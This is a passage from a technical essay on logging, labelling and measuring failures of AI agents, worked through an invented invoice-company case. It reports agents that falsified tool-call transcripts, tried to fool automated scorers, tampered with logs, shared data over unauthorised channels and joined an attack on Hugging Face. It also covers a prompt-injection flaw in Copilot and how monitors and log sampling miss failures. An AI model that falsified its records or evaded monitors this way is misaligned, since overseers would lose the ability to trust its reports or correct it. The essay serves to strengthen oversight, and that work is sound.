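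METR's findings support this approach. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it read expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and many said explicitly that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. The commands alone often would not have revealed that motive. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

Pei's draft, by contrast, forbids implementations from requiring a model's hidden chain of thought. Developers may record a summary or explanation that the model writes, but they must label it self-reported and not treat it as an authoritative description of what the model computed. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log altogether because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and some providers may forbid logging it.

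There is also evidence that written reasoning can mislead. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research showing that it doesn't always match what led the model to its answer, and an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led some to hide it. METR's agents seemed to assume that a scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, and they might have written less openly otherwise. Somebody also has to interpret the reasoning, and METR found that its analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description.

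These positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI uses reasoning mainly to decide where to look, while Pei is concerned with what an investigator may treat as established. If A had written that the account name must have come from payroll, an investigator would know to check the file record. But if A's reasoning never mentions payroll, that doesn't rule out access during A's run, because the script could have opened the file without anything in the model's input to indicate it. It makes sense to keep the reasoning where the provider allows it, label it self-reported, and confirm anything important from another source.

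### When agents falsify the transcript

METR found that some agents had falsified the record of their tool calls in at least 96 of the about 1,300 transcripts it examined, or roughly 7%. Every case it found was a small test and easy to spot. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some known cases. It can't rule out subtler falsification, but it would have expected to see some cases of intermediate severity if agents had managed anything more ambitious.

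OpenAI also reports that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

Both statements can be true, depending on what OpenAI means. Graders and monitors may have read a separate copy that the agents never altered, though METR's account makes this less likely. OpenAI didn't use a model to grade these transcripts, but METR guesses that such a model would have read transcripts like the ones METR had. OpenAI may instead be describing a different set of attempts, since its review also covered training. Or it may use "affected" to mean that an attempt changed a grade or hid something from a monitor, which small tests need not do.

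The statements would conflict if METR read the same logs that graders and monitors see and if OpenAI means that no false entry ever appeared in those logs. Neither organisation describes the different copies of the logs in enough detail to settle this. The safer conclusion is that agents falsified some records that investigators relied on, but that nobody has shown that this concealed a serious action.

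A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because it would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. Comparing tool calls with system calls recorded outside the agents' environment might have exposed the false entries, as long as the agents couldn't reach the system call recorder too.

### What sampling, truncation and deletion remove

Companies rarely keep complete logs. Each way of reducing a log changes what it can contain, so choosing how to reduce it is a decision about the event ontology, just as choosing event types is.

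Suppose a company keeps each event at random with probability $p$, independently of the others. A failure that consists of $k$ events survives in full with probability

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ events survive}) = p^k.$$

The invoice failure has five: A runs the script, the script opens the payroll file, A writes the note, B reads it, and B changes the payment order. Even if the company records all five before sampling, few complete copies will remain:

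| Share of events kept | Chance that all five survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |

At a 10% sampling rate, if the same failure happened every week for a year, the chance of keeping at least one complete copy would be about 1 in 1,900. The sample would often include a fragment, such as B's reading of a note, but it would look like ordinary work. Error rates for single events would still be fairly accurate, so the engineers might never notice a problem with the sample.

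Sampling larger units works much better. If the company keeps 10% of runs in full, it has a 1% chance of keeping both A's run and B's. If it first links runs that used the same note and then keeps 10% of the linked groups, the chance is 10%, which is 10,000 times the chance with individual events.

Pei recommends waiting until a run has ended and keeping the full record if there was a violation, an anomaly or a failure. This is sensible for failures the company already knows how to detect. In the invoice case, both tasks passed their tests, so nothing would have triggered the rule. The company should also keep a random sample of complete groups that looked normal.

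Truncation, redaction and retention limits remove evidence in more specific ways:

- **Truncation.** If the log keeps only the first 200 characters of each tool result, a line about supplier 17 near the end of the list disappears every time.
- **Redaction.** If a filter replaces personal details, A's note might become "Supplier 17 is paid into [removed]". B's decision is then hard to explain, and nobody can tell whether the note contained payroll data.
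- **Retention.** If the company deletes logs after 30 days, it loses any failure that takes longer to discover.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, 69 days after the first message in the repository. Logs kept for 30 days would have gone back only to 20 June. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a usage policy violation. Under a rule like this, the records of a failure are deleted when the default period ends unless someone has already classified it as a problem.

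### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. B, which orders payments to suppliers, probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants would be.

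*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider, which develops the system, monitor it after release, and help the deployer, which uses the system, monitor its operation.

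Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no equivalent list for agents and doesn't mention tool calls, file reads or messages between agents. One provider could reasonably conclude that unauthorised reads are relevant to identifying risk and log them, but another might log less. Zhao also notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

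Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act*. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Other laws can change these periods. Six months would have covered the 69 days in OpenAI's case.

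None of these duties apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties apply to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Articles written before the amendment often give the old deadline.

### What an incident investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues go into much more detail than the Act, dividing the causes of an agent incident into three kinds. System factors come from the agent's development and design, such as its training data or scaffold. Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, including the tools and information available. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent noticed, interpreted, decided or acted, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

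In the invoice case, the script in A's folder was a contextual factor, and so was the account's technical access to payroll, which A's task didn't require. If the scaffold was supposed to check scripts before running them and missed this one, that would be a system factor. If the script's output had made its source obvious and A had overlooked this, that would be a cognitive error. To decide among these explanations, investigators need three kinds of information. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should keep and provide on request:

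| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the log, with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, and settings needed to repeat the run | Training and design documents, records of changes, and a way to run the same version again |
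| Tools | The tools, their versions, and what they let the agent do | Actions attempted, results returned, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The paper illustrates the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public accounts described what happened but left out the information needed to work out why the model complied or whether the fix was adequate.

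Regulators and researchers haven't agreed on a standard incident report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds disagreement about whether a report should contain enough to analyse causes or only enough to identify incidents that deserve investigation. It is also unclear which fields should be mandatory and how a report should describe several interacting systems. The invoice company would face this last problem, because a report about A alone would leave out the delayed payment and a report about B alone would leave out the payroll file.

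### Privacy against completeness

The records that investigators want are often the ones that can do the most harm if they leak. A's trajectory, for example, contains names from payroll. But if the company deletes all text from its logs, it can't expect to find failures like A's note, which is improper only because of what it contains.

Encryption makes the choice less stark. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep hashes and basic details in the log and encrypt the content of each event under its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can check that the content matches the hashes. The protection is weaker if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, because that key unlocks every event in it.

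Replacing salaries with simple hashes doesn't make a log anonymous. Pei warns that when a value has few possibilities, someone can guess it, for example by hashing every plausible salary and looking for a match.

The method in *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets a company permanently erase old content without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers a hash of the content and not the encrypted text. The entry still proves that a decision took place and what its outcome was, which works well for showing that a manager approved a payment. The method is less useful for the note, because an investigator would know that A wrote `s17.txt` on Monday but could never find out whether it mentioned payroll.

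Long retention is therefore easiest to justify for actors, times, permissions and file names, which take up little space and usually reveal less than the content. For content, it is reasonable to keep an encrypted copy for at least six months, extend that period when an alert or complaint arrives, and log everyone who opens it. The period can be shorter for agents that handle medical or payroll data, if the company accepts that it will miss some failures that come to light late. Any erasure should leave a visible mark, as it does in aiAuthZ, which records it as an entry in the chain. An auditor who later counts notes containing payroll data can then report the erased ones as unknown instead of counting them as zero.

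## Labelling events and turning them into rates

Before an auditor can count the notes that contain payroll data, someone has to decide which notes those are, because log entries like A's command that wrote `s17.txt` aren't labelled. To calculate a rate, the company has to label each entry and choose a number to divide by. Either choice can change the rate as much as a real change in the agents' behaviour.

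### Rules, model judges and open coding

The simplest labels come from rules. A rule such as "Alert if a process opens `payroll.csv`" takes no judgment to apply and gives the same answer every time. When a label depends on what a text means, rules work less well, and evaluators usually turn to a model judge.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks for violations that a program can verify from tool arguments, results or changes to the environment, and a language model to judge the rest. The judge receives the request and the visible history, but not the agent's hidden reasoning or the run's experimental condition, so it can't favour one condition.

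Model judges are more reliable on some labels than others. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, three people labelled each of 200 instances. Model judges agreed strongly with the majority label for file reads, environment integrity and resource exhaustion. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this requires tracking every action through a long log.

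Human labels are also an imperfect standard. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people labelled each of 160 runs as safe or unsafe, and agreed on 80.0%. The judge, GPT-5.4, matched individual people's labels 78.1% of the time, so it disagreed with people about as often as they disagreed with each other. Where the two people agreed, the judge matched them in 85.2% of runs.

Some disagreement probably comes from treating two questions as one: whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope, and whether it did something unsafe, even at the user's request. On Monday, for example, A's script opened a file that nobody had cleared A to use, but opening it harmed nobody. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) has its judge answer the two questions separately. The judge's instructions also state that an empty list of suspicious passages from an earlier filtering step is not proof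 of safety.

All these methods need a list of categories at the start, and open coding builds that list from the data. Readers write a short description of each thing they notice, group similar descriptions, and turn the groups into categories. For *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate in games, a language model first proposed its own names for the patterns it found. The researchers then merged similar names and reviewed the result, ending up with five main labels and three additional tags. A judge applied these to 720 games, round by round.

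Open coding can reveal a failure that nobody had thought of, such as messages in a package repository. But categories built from one set of logs will fit those logs well, so a fair test must use different logs.

### Typed events and quoted tags

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, rely on fixed categories. A language model, called the parser, reads an agent's trace and fills in eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. The values come from fixed lists, and the parser must enter "unknown" for anything the trace doesn't support. Rules then use the fields to allow or refuse the action. A simplified record of A's note might be:

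```
action.type             write
data.sensitivity        unknown
recipient.affiliation   internal
authorization.status    unknown
```

Forcing the parser to write "unknown" discourages it from guessing, but the rules treat "unknown" as a value like any other. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the condition `data.sensitivity not_in {confidential}` is therefore true when the sensitivity is unknown. A rule that allows everything not marked confidential would then allow A's note. The rule has to exclude both values, with `not_in {confidential, unknown}`. Otherwise it treats missing information as a sign that nothing is wrong, as the company's weekly report did when it turned empty cells into zeros.

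The parser also has to reduce each trace to the single event that decides whether the behaviour was safe. Monday's run has two candidates, the payroll file and the note, and the one the parser doesn't pick isn't counted. *ATBench* (2026), one of the three benchmarks used to test VEPA, has a similar limit. Its annotators give an unsafe run one main label per dimension, such as how the agent failed, and don't tag incidental problems. A test on these labels can't show how often the parser drops a second violation.

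Nguyen and colleagues validated the final decisions but not the fields. They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases flagged, averaged over "allow" and "refuse". VEPA scored 0.81 out of 1 on ASSEBench-Safety, another benchmark, and 0.76 on ATBench. These scores include only events to which an active rule applied, about 80% and 88% of events by the last round. The researchers acknowledge that the parser can make mistakes or be fooled, but they don't report a separate error rate for it, so a wrong decision could come from a bad rule or a badly filled field.

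With the default settings, a new rule also needs at least 13 labelled examples in its favour before it takes effect, or about 32 if one example contradicts it. That is sensible for common problems, but a rule against a failure that happens four times a year would not take effect for more than three years.

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used open coding instead. They collected 565 sentences from 20 papers in which researchers described what agents did. A model suggested a category for each sentence, and six authors reviewed the suggestions. The result, Act-ONOMY, is a tree of 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories called leaves. When a model applies the tree to a trajectory, it must attach a quotation to every tag. For example, one agent's "Let's submit the changes" received the tag Executing → Terminating → Terminate rollout with submission.

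A reader can check each tag against its quotation. But the ten actions describe what an agent did without sorting it into safety categories. Running `reconcile.py` would get a tag for executing code whether or not A had permission to run it.

Gao and colleagues measured agreement mostly with Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

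$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. They report these values (the last row uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers):

| Labellers | Material | Actions | Sub-actions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20 sentences from papers | 0.87 | 0.72 | Not given |
| People with each other | 90 quotations from trajectories | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
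| People with each of three models | 36 quotations from trajectories | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Three models with each other | 523 passages from trajectories | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The sub-actions were reliable on sentences from papers but much less so on real trajectories. This may be because papers tend to describe what an agent is designed to do, a limitation that Gao and colleagues mention. At the leaf level, the models agreed with each other far more than people did, but they agreed with people no more than people agreed among themselves. The models' agreement may just reflect a shared way of interpreting the categories. Only the ten actions look reliable enough to count.

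To measure the rate of unauthorised reads, the company would do better with typed events, because they have a field for authorisation. Quoted tags are more useful for finding behaviour that the company's list leaves out. The company could also apply the tags' quotation rule to every field that the parser fills in, so that a reviewer could measure the parser's errors directly.

### What a judge's errors do to a rare failure

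Let $\pi$ be the true share of runs with a violation, $s$ the share of those runs that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. The judge will report a rate of

$$\pi_{\text{reported}} = s\pi + f(1 - \pi).$$

Suppose 2% of runs contain a violation, and the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean runs. The measured violation rate will be 6.7%. In 200 runs, the judge will flag about 13, of which fewer than four contain a violation. If the company eliminated every violation, the measured rate would fall only to 5%.

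The company can correct for this if it knows $s$ and $f$:

$$\pi = \frac{\pi_{\text{reported}} - f}{s - f}.$$

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label random samples of both the runs it flagged and the runs it passed. Checking only the flagged runs shows how many flags are false but not how many violations the judge missed. If a failure is rare, a random sample of passed runs may contain no missed cases, which is one reason to plant some failures on purpose.

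Agreement of 85% may therefore be fine for a benchmark in which many runs are unsafe, and useless for measuring a rate of 2%.

### How a category can set the trend

OpenAI's finding that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during training while the overall rate stayed roughly flat may sound contradictory. The serious cases included sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share. Invented numbers show how the two trends fit together:

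| Runs with unauthorised communication, per 10,000 | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 99 | 90 |
| Severe | 1 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

The company would report no change if it used a single category, but a tenfold rise in severe cases if it counted those separately. The total shows how often agents use channels they shouldn't, while the severe rate better indicates how much damage they might do. OpenAI drew its severe curve on an expanded vertical scale, so readers can't compare the two slopes by eye, and a steep rise may still involve few runs.

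If a category is split into fifty subcategories, the rates of a few will probably rise by chance, and someone who looks for a trend afterwards will find one. It is safer to define severity before looking at the curve, and the severity levels that OpenAI is developing for escalation could serve this purpose. Some boundaries will still be hard to draw. OpenAI notes that finding a hidden shortcut counts as cheating in some tasks but is what developers want in others.

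How broadly a category is defined affects the rate, even when no trend is being measured. METR's figure of at least 20% for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts is based on a narrow definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

METR also had to merge categories. An analysis agent defined 56 subcategories of work on the agents' message board, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of them. When the investigators grouped these into broader categories, they found that the model was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so they combined the two. The merged curve is more trustworthy, but it can't show whether agents were moving from one method to the other.

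*Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which studies how language models plan their bids, found that coarser labels were more reliable. A fixed rule and a model judge labelled the same 2,573 plans. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.36 with ten labels, 0.45 when two pairs of labels were merged, and 0.55 with only broad categories.

Broad categories are easier to apply consistently, but they can hide a change that narrow ones reveal. If OpenAI had merged minor and severe communication because its reviewers kept confusing them, the rise would not have shown up. A company can store the narrow label with each event, publish only the categories that labellers can tell apart, and return to the narrow ones when it has a better judge or clearer definitions. Clearer definitions can greatly improve agreement. In Gao and colleagues' study, kappa for actions rose from 0.53 on an early batch of sentences to 0.87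 on new ones after about an hour and a half of discussion and a revised set of boundary rules.

### What counts as one item

METR sorted the board's entries a second time by content, using text patterns. Most patterns match the first word of an agent's message, such as "ASK", "HOLD" or "REPLY". The labels therefore depend partly on how agents labelled their own messages, so an order that an agent headed "INFO" would count as information.

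The shares also depend on the unit, because most entries were fragments of files. Leaving out the entries that METR couldn't categorise, the same board looks like this:

| Content | Share of entries | Share when each file counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 93.7% | 7.7% |
| Information and ideas | 3.4% | 49.1% |
| Questions and requests | 1.7% | 25.3% |
| Results | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| Coordination | 0.3% | 5.0% |
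| Automated logs | 0.3% | 4.1% |

Someone who has to pay for storage needs the middle column. The right-hand column is much better for understanding what the agents were doing, though it counts a long plan and a one-word greeting equally.

### Twelve violations and three rates

Suppose the invoice company reviews 200 runs with 10,000 tool calls between them. It finds 12 violations, all in the same 4 runs. The violations could give three different headlines:

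| Unit | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 12 / 10,000 | 0.12% | How many calls would a reviewer have to stop? |
| Run | 4 / 200 | 2% | If a manager gives an agent a task, how likely is a violation? |
| Incident | 1, if the four runs acted together | 1 in this period | How often does the company have something to investigate? |

None of these is wrong, but the first is the easiest to misuse. If agents start making twice as many harmless calls per task, the rate per call halves without anyone being safer. For a claim such as "our agents stay within their authority", it is usually better to report the rate per run and the number of incidents.

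The three figures also differ in how much evidence stands behind them. The usual error bar for a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent observations is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the tool calls, this gives 0.05% to 0.19%. But the calls are not independent, because a run that has broken one rule is more likely to break another. With $m$ calls in each run and a correlation of $\rho$ between calls in the same run, the variance grows by a factor of

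$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

If each run made 50 calls and each of the four bad runs had three violations, $\rho$ is only about 0.04, but the variance roughly triples. The error bar then extends from almost zero to 0.24%.

Counting runs solves that problem only if the runs are independent. In that case, 4 runs out of 200 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 5%. But if the agent in all four runs had read the same note saying where to find the payroll file, the four runs would count as one independent event. An exact calculation for a single event gives a range of about 0.03 to 5.6 incidents per 200 runs. The company can't estimate from one incident how many runs the next would involve.

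These figures differed widely in the OpenAI incident. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 58% of those on the message board, but at most about 3.5% of all the agents in those experiments, because METR puts the total in the tens of thousands. The attack can also be counted as one incident. Similarly, agents posted working code for others to copy, so the 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls are not 96 independent discoveries.

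The company should therefore group runs by a stated rule, such as "all runs that read the same note", before it calculates anything, and treat each group as one observation when calculating error bars. If only one group contains violations, it should report the count without a percentage.

Two smaller choices also affect the rate. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* counts only violations that the agent carried out, not actions that it only proposed or that a safeguard blocked. This suits a measure of harm, but a measure of the agent's tendencies should include the blocked attempts. The evaluators also drop a run from the denominator if they can't reach a verdict and have found no violation. If that happened to 20 of the company's 200 runs, its rate would be 4 out of 180, or 2.2%. The true figure could be anywhere from 2% (if all 20 were clean) to 12% (if none were).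 The paper tracks how many runs received a verdict, and a company should publish that number beside the rate.

### Failures in which nothing happens

A missed obligation, such as a skipped check or an unreported fault, leaves no event to label, so the company needs a model of what should have happened.

Suppose it decides that the finance manager must confirm any claim about a supplier before an agent delays a payment because of it. As a rule:

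```
trigger    an agent delays a payment because of a note
expected   the finance manager confirms the note
deadline   before the payment file goes to the bank
result     confirmed in time                      pass
           not confirmed, approval log complete   violation
           not confirmed, gap in approval log     unknown
```

The period the rule checks begins when B changes the payment order on Tuesday. If the file goes to the bank and a complete approval log contains no confirmation, this counts as a violation under the rule, even though no log entry describes one.

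The denominator for an omission rate is the number of triggers. If agents delayed 40 payments, the manager confirmed 31, and the log had gaps for 3 of the others, the remaining 6 are violations. The violation rate is then between 15% and 22.5%, depending on the three unknown cases. Dividing the 6 violations by 10,000 tool calls instead would give 0.06%, which would make a frequently missed check look rare.

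The same kind of rule can find unreported faults. The trigger is a fault that affects the result, and the expected event is a mention of it in the final answer. But the rule never starts if the fault left no log entry, so the agents with the poorest logs will seem to report every fault. The trigger may also need its own label. For example, "because of a note" requires evidence that the note influenced B. Any delayed payment in a run where an agent read a note about that supplier would be easier to detect as a trigger, but it would raise some false alarms.

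Neither labelling scheme handles omissions well. VEPA's parser may choose something that the agent "left unperformed" as its one event, but each rule tests the fields of a single event, so the parser would have to recognise both that confirmation was required and that it was missing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not capture requirements that involve time or several steps.

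Quoted tags can capture an omission only if the agent talks about it. Gao and colleagues found a pattern they call "submit anyway, without verifying", in which a coding agent recognises that it can't test its work and submits it regardless. It occurred in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. If the pattern were unrelated to success, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. Of the same 32 runs, 15 had no tag for checking the work against a known standard. Some of those agents may have checked in a way that the tags missed, but others may never have thought of checking, which would leave nothing to quote.

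METR searched about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident for agents that tried to warn people. It found between three and six that briefly considered warning someone and none that tried. This establishes fairly well that warnings were absent. Whether each omission is a violation depends on whether the agents had a duty to report, which can't be determined by searching transcripts.

### Categories added after an incident

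After an incident, people know what to look for and find more of it. METR's early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. Investigators found some while following up on its results, but only a new search specifically for transcript tampering turned up the 96 cases. Plotting the two searches as a time series would show a sudden rise in tampering that came from the change in search.

Ignoring false alarms, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that the labels catch. Suppose the company's old labels caught 20% of improper notes and its new ones catch 80%. If the true rate halves from 2% to 1% of runs, the reported rate still doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%.

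The remedy is to apply the new category to the old logs, with the same judge and instructions. OpenAI did something like this in its retrospective review, so the labels don't change halfway through its two curves.

OpenAI designed its search already knowing about the incident, which involved agents from the end of training. A search tuned to those agents' behaviour may miss clumsier versions of it from the beginning of training, which would make a rise look steeper than it was. Reviewers could check for this by labelling a random sample of early and late runs, without knowing which were which, and comparing the share of cases the search missed in each group.

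Labellers should also not know how a run ended. A labeller who knows that supplier 17's payment was late sees A's note as an obvious warning, but might not have flagged an identical note that led to nothing.

Relabelling can't supply fields that the old log never had. If the company recorded file access only from June, its May figure for openings of the payroll file stays "unknown". VEPA has the same problem because its list of fields is fixed in advance. Nguyen and colleagues say it can't represent a failure that needs a new attribute until someone extends the list. For A's note, that attribute might be the source of a fact.

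Relabelling everything can also be expensive. The company can instead apply the old and new categories to one random sample from the same month and publish both rates, so readers can roughly estimate how much of the change comes from the labels. The company should store each label with the version of the category list and the name of the judge that applied it. If the old logs no longer exist, it should start a new series and mark the break on the chart.

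## Testing whether the log would show a failure

The company's failure rates count only failures that left evidence in the log and that someone then found. The company can test both conditions by causing failures on purpose and first checking whether they leave evidence in the log.

### Pairs of runs that differ only in the failure

For each failure that matters, the company prepares two runs that differ only in whether the failure happens. For the payroll file, it needs two scripts that print the same names, one reading them from bank statements and the other from a decoy payroll file with invented employees. An agent might act differently the second time, so the company should replay a fixed list of tool calls instead of letting the model choose them. It then compares the two records, ignoring times, process numbers and anything else that varies between two harmless runs. If no difference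 remains, the log does not meet the visibility condition for this failure.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, automated a similar check. They ran five multi-agent applications on five inputs each, once normally and once with each of ten faults, such as a tool that returned an error or a safety check with a forged result. A program then confirmed that each of the 250 faulty traces contained the expected sign of its fault. Most signs were clear. But when the researchers delayed a reply between agents by about 15 seconds, the measured time ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the normal run, because the receiving agent's own working time varied. A faulty trace can therefore differ from a normal one without containing a reliable sign of the fault.

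### How soon the difference appears

In *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath and colleagues (1995) studied a closely related problem in machines that move between states through events, only some of which an observer can see. A fault is an event the observer can't see. It is diagnosable if the observer can always identify it within a fixed number of later events.

Let $s$ be any sequence of events that ends with the fault $f$, let $t$ be a continuation of $s$, and let $P$ remove every event that the observer can't see. Then $f$ is diagnosable if there is a number $n$ such that, for all such $s$ and $t$,

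$$|t| \geq n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every possible execution } w \text{ with } P(w) = P(st) \text{ contains } f.$$

The visibility condition compares finished records, and diagnosability adds a deadline. Here is a simplified version of A's run with four states, in which the log contains only the entries in quotation marks:

```
1 ready              → 2   script opens payroll (not logged)
1 ready              → 3   "list printed"
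2 payroll open       → 4   "list printed"
3 finished, clean    → 3   "ok" every night
4 finished, breach   → 4   "ok" every night
```

The log contains "list printed", "ok", "ok" and so on whether or not the script opened payroll. Waiting for more entries never shows which happened, so the fault is not diagnosable.

Suppose the file server sends a nightly report, and the entry in state 4 becomes "payroll opened". After the fault, the log gains "list printed" and then "payroll opened", which only a breach can produce. The fault is therefore diagnosable with $n = 2$, and the company learns of it on Monday night.

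In a third version, the server reports only when an administrator asks. State 4 may then produce "ok" for any number of nights before "payroll opened". If the administrator always asks eventually, the log will show every breach, but no single $n$ limits the delay for all of them. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a system like this diagnosable without a uniform bound on the delay. That isn't good enough for the company, because B's payments go out on Tuesday and the log may not show the breach by then.

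A program can test such a model by running two copies together, one with the fault and one without, and allowing a logged step only when both copies log the same entry. In the first version, both copies start in state 1. One opens payroll and moves to state 2. Both then print the list and move to states 4 and 3, where both can log "ok" forever. That endless shared record proves that the fault isn't diagnosable. With the nightly report, the copies in states 4 and 3 have no entry in common, so the search ends. According to *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), checking diagnosability for a fixed set of observable events takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model.

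Nobody has a complete model of what an agent with a shell can do, so the company's pairs are only a sample of the pairs that such a program would search. A pair with identical records proves that the log has a blind spot, but the log may still have one even if the records differ in every pair tested.

### Planting harmless failures

Once the records differ, the company can test whether anyone notices. It plants harmless failures among ordinary runs, such as a script that opens the decoy file or an email to an address the company owns. The reviewers shouldn't know when this will happen. Someone with authority over the response should keep a list of the planted cases outside the log, so that they can call off an investigation in time and leave these cases out of the company's failure rates.

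Suppose the company plants three kinds of failure 20 times each, with these invented results:

| Planted failure | In the log | Flagged | Understood by someone who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script opens the decoy payroll file | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| A note passes on a fact from the decoy file | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| A scheduled job opens the decoy file after the run has ended | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheduled jobs are unrecorded failures, perhaps because the monitor stops when the run does. Fifteen of the notes are unclassified because the log contains their text but no rule marks it as improper. Six of the script's file openings are unreviewed because they raised an alert that no one reviewed. The company would need a different fix for each type of failure. The average detection rate over all 60 cases is 28%, which does not describe any of the three failures.

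Software for planting faults already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a layer that can, for example, delay a model call and mark the affected span as faulted. The company should remove that mark from the copy reviewers see, as Zhang and colleagues did with theirs. The "Fault Signals Rate" in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) resembles the first column of results. To measure it, the study injects 13 kinds of fault into services written by coding agents and checks whether the logs contain any evidence of them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that monitoring can record failures inside components but miss those at the boundaries between them. Some of the planted failures should therefore cross a boundary, as A's note does.

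Zhang and colleagues also tested readers on their planted faults. The strongest model they tried, DeepSeek-v4-pro, read each trace and ranked the possible faults. Its first three guesses included the right one this often:

| Fault | Cases recognised, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Tool responds about 15 seconds late | 11 |
| Agent repeats the same tool call | 2 |
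| Safety check has a forged "pass" | 1 |

Each trace with repeated calls contained at least three identical ones, so the reader had the evidence but failed to use it. The forged "pass" is a problem with the record, because it looked just like a real approval. Giving the models a normal run of the same input didn't help, since the genuine check had also returned "pass". To expose the forgery, a log would need to include the rule and the request that the check examined, so that a second program could repeat the decision. A normal run did help with some other faults, raising one model's recognition of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35.

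### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that in 300 independent runs, nobody reports a script opening the payroll file. If the true rate is $p$ and every case would have come to light, the chance of this clean result is $(1 - p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The company can therefore say that the rate is probably below about 1%. But in the planted tests, only 12 of 20 file openings, or 60%, reached someone who understood them. The rate of failures that would come to light is $0.6p$, so the bound becomes

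$$p \approx \frac{0.0099}{0.6} \approx 0.017,$$

or about 1.7%. Bringing it back down to 1% would take about 500 clean runs.

Twenty tests don't measure the detection rate precisely either. Twelve successes out of 20 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 36%, which would raise the bound to about 2.8%. If the 300 runs came in 30 groups whose members shared notes, and each group counts as one observation, the bound is 9.5% of groups even with perfect detection.

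The detection rate for the scheduled job is zero, so no bound can be calculated by dividing by it. The company could complete a million clean runs without learning anything about how often the failure happens.

### Deleting one field at a time

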